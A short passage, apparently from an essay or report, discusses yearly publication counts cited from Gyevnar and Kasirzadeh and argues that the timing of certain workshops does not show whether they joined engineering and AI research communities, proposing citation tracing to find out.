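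Publications rose from 10 in 2017 to 21 in 2018, 41 in 2019 and 61 in 2020, according to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's yearly totals, which appear to count some papers more than once. The workshops began during this rise, but so did much of the commercial use of deep learning, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest as a partial cause. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the workshops joined the two communities. Someone would have to trace ideas through citations, starting with the papers that engineers and AI researchers presented in the same sessions, to see whether either group used the other's work in the following years.
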